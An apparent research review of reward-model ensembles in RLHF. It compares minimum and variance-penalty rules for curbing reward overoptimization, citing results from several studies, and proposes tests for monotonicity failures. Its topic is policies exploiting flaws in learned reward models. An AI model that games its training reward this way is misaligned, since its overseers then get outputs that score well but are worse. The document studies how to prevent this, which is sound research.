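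Yang and colleagues also combined several of these reward models by averaging their rewards and subtracting a penalty based on the variance that each model assigned to its own prediction. This penalty ignores disagreement between the models, so the rule is monotone in their scores. It also produced better gold scores than the plain ensemble. An uncertainty penalty can evidently help without penalising a response because one model scores it higher than the others do.

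*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* tested a penalty on the standard deviation of rewards across five low-rank adapters. For summarization, the experiments used a policy with 1.3 billion parameters, reward models with 350 million parameters and a gold model with 6 billion parameters. Optimizing the ensemble's mean reward caused significant overoptimization. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean eliminated this overoptimization in an experiment with four random seeds.

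This tests the penalty more cleanly than a comparison with a single reward model would, because both runs used the same kind of ensemble. However, it compares a penalty with no penalty, rather than a monotone penalty with one that can violate monotonicity. With five ensemble members, the researchers' score is monotone everywhere only if the coefficient on the standard deviation is 0.5 or less.

They also found that the usefulness of disagreement depended on how they trained the adapters. With ordinary adapters, disagreement grew rapidly until the policy's KL divergence reached about 50. After that, it did little to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimized policies, whose divergence was roughly 50 to 100. When they added a training term that pushes the adapters' weights apart, disagreement grew more gradually as optimization continued.

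The second task was to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions helpfully. Reward-model accuracy was 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model, 71.0% for an ensemble of ordinary adapters, and 72.0% for the more diverse ensemble. The policy trained with the diverse ensemble and the penalty earned a higher gold score than one trained in the standard way. The two policies also used different reward models, so the penalty may not account for all of that gain.

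Ahmed and colleagues used the minimum reward across their ensemble and did not test a variance penalty. They cited earlier findings that uncertainty penalties prevent overoptimization no better than the minimum does. Their policy and reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, and their gold model had 6.7 billion. Over three random seeds, ordinary PPO overoptimized, while three scoring heads on one shared language model reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. The shared version needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

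They wrote that they stopped at three ensemble members because earlier work had found no gain from four or five. Coste and colleagues, however, reported a noticeable gap between three and four members and little difference between four and five. The success of taking the minimum reward across three members is still evidence that a monotone rule can work well, but it doesn't show how a variance penalty would have performed in the same experiment.

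### Results with larger models

In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested the minimum and the variance penalty on larger models. They trained a gold model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 preference pairs and used it to label 30,000 more. Their ensembles had four members each, with 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters, and their policy had 7 billion.

Most of Dai and colleagues' baselines, including the ensembles, still suffered from overoptimization. This weakens the claim that a conservative ensemble is enough on its own, though it doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiment, which also found some overoptimization in PPO without a KL penalty. Dai and colleagues suggest that the ensemble members may share errors on unfamiliar responses, which a monotone variance penalty would not fix. Their own method lowers the estimated value of tokens that the reward model's training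 data do not support, and it achieved the highest gold scores at all three sizes.

Zhang and colleagues tested ensemble penalties with 7-billion-parameter policies and reward models trained on human preferences. One baseline penalised disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, and another used five low-rank adapters. They compared these with two methods that estimate uncertainty from the final features of a single reward model. One penalises each response separately, while the other, AdvPO, searches a confidence region for the reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole.

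GPT-4 and human labellers judged pairs of responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first method won minus the percentage it lost.

| Comparison | Assistant conversations | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model penalty against ordinary PPO | 6.5 | 20 |
| Single-model penalty against three-model ensemble | 8.5 | 38 |
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 11.0 | 57 |
| AdvPO against three-model ensemble | 12.5 | 57 |
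| AdvPO against five-adapter ensemble | 46.5 | 68 |

The other methods beat the three-model ensemble by at least as much as they beat ordinary PPO, which suggests that the ensemble did not improve on PPO. The five-adapter ensemble appears to have done worse still. This evidence is indirect, because a method's margins over two others do not determine how those two would compare directly. The three-model ensemble's members were also smaller than the 7-billion-parameter reward model used by the single-model methods, which may explain part of the difference.

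In a separate experiment with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, Zhang and colleagues recorded responses every ten steps of PPO. On the summarization task, disagreement among the three smaller reward models did not rise steadily as the learned reward moved further from the gold score. It did not rise steadily with five models either.

The earlier results have therefore only partly held up. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) still cites them as evidence that conservative scores can substantially reduce overoptimization, especially when labels are noisy. The larger PPO experiments give less reason to expect an ensemble penalty to prevent overoptimization, or to always beat training without one. Those experiments did not repeat the best-of-n test, so they do not overturn its result.

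### Counting monotonicity failures

Coste and colleagues report gold scores, win rates and average variances, but they do not count monotonicity failures. The main results of the other experiments take a similar form. Counting these failures would require only the scores that an experimenter already calculates to apply the penalty.

The best-of-n experiment already provides a suitable design, with five member scores and a gold score for each of 12,500 responses to 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, an experimenter would select the response with the highest variance-penalised score. The penalty has caused a failure if all five members score another response strictly higher. Repeating the check with the minimum or the mean should give no failures, which would help catch mistakes in the code.

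When several candidates dominate the selected response, the experimenter should decide in advance which one to compare it with. Picking the one with the highest gold score would exaggerate the harm. A better choice is the one with the highest monotone mean–variance score at the same λ, because this score agrees with the variance-penalized score inside the domain of monotonicity. The experimenter would then subtract the selected response's gold score from the dominating response's and average the differences over all failures.

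The harm from failures depends on how often they occur and on the average difference in gold score between the dominating response and the one chosen. If failures occurred for 5% of prompts and the dominating responses scored 0.4 higher on average, choosing them instead would raise the average gold score across all prompts by only 0.02. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produced no failures, the experimenter could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 0.3%. A negative average difference would mean that the penalty was right on average to reject the dominating response, which could happen if all the ensemble members overrated it.

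To help explain the result, the experimenter could match each failure with a pair in which one response dominates the other by a similar average margin but has little variance. If the dominating response's gold advantage were smaller in the failures than in these pairs, high variance would be a sign of lower quality even among responses that every member prefers. That would support some penalty for variance, though not necessarily one large enough to reverse the ranking.

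The experimenter should repeat the count with different values of λ and numbers of candidates. A larger set contains more responses with one extreme score, but its winner also tends to have higher scores and so is harder to dominate. The experimenter should also do the count with both raw scores and scores adjusted to a common zero point for each prompt, because offsets can change which response the penalty selects.

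PPO needs a different test because it has no fixed list of candidates. An experimenter could train one group of policies with the variance penalty and another with the monotone mean–variance score, using the same λ, KL coefficient and random seeds. The two rules give identical rewards to every response inside the domain, so any consistent difference in gold scores must come from responses outside it. The experimenter should record the members' scores from the first training step, because the variance penalty may make responses outside the domain rare by the end of training.
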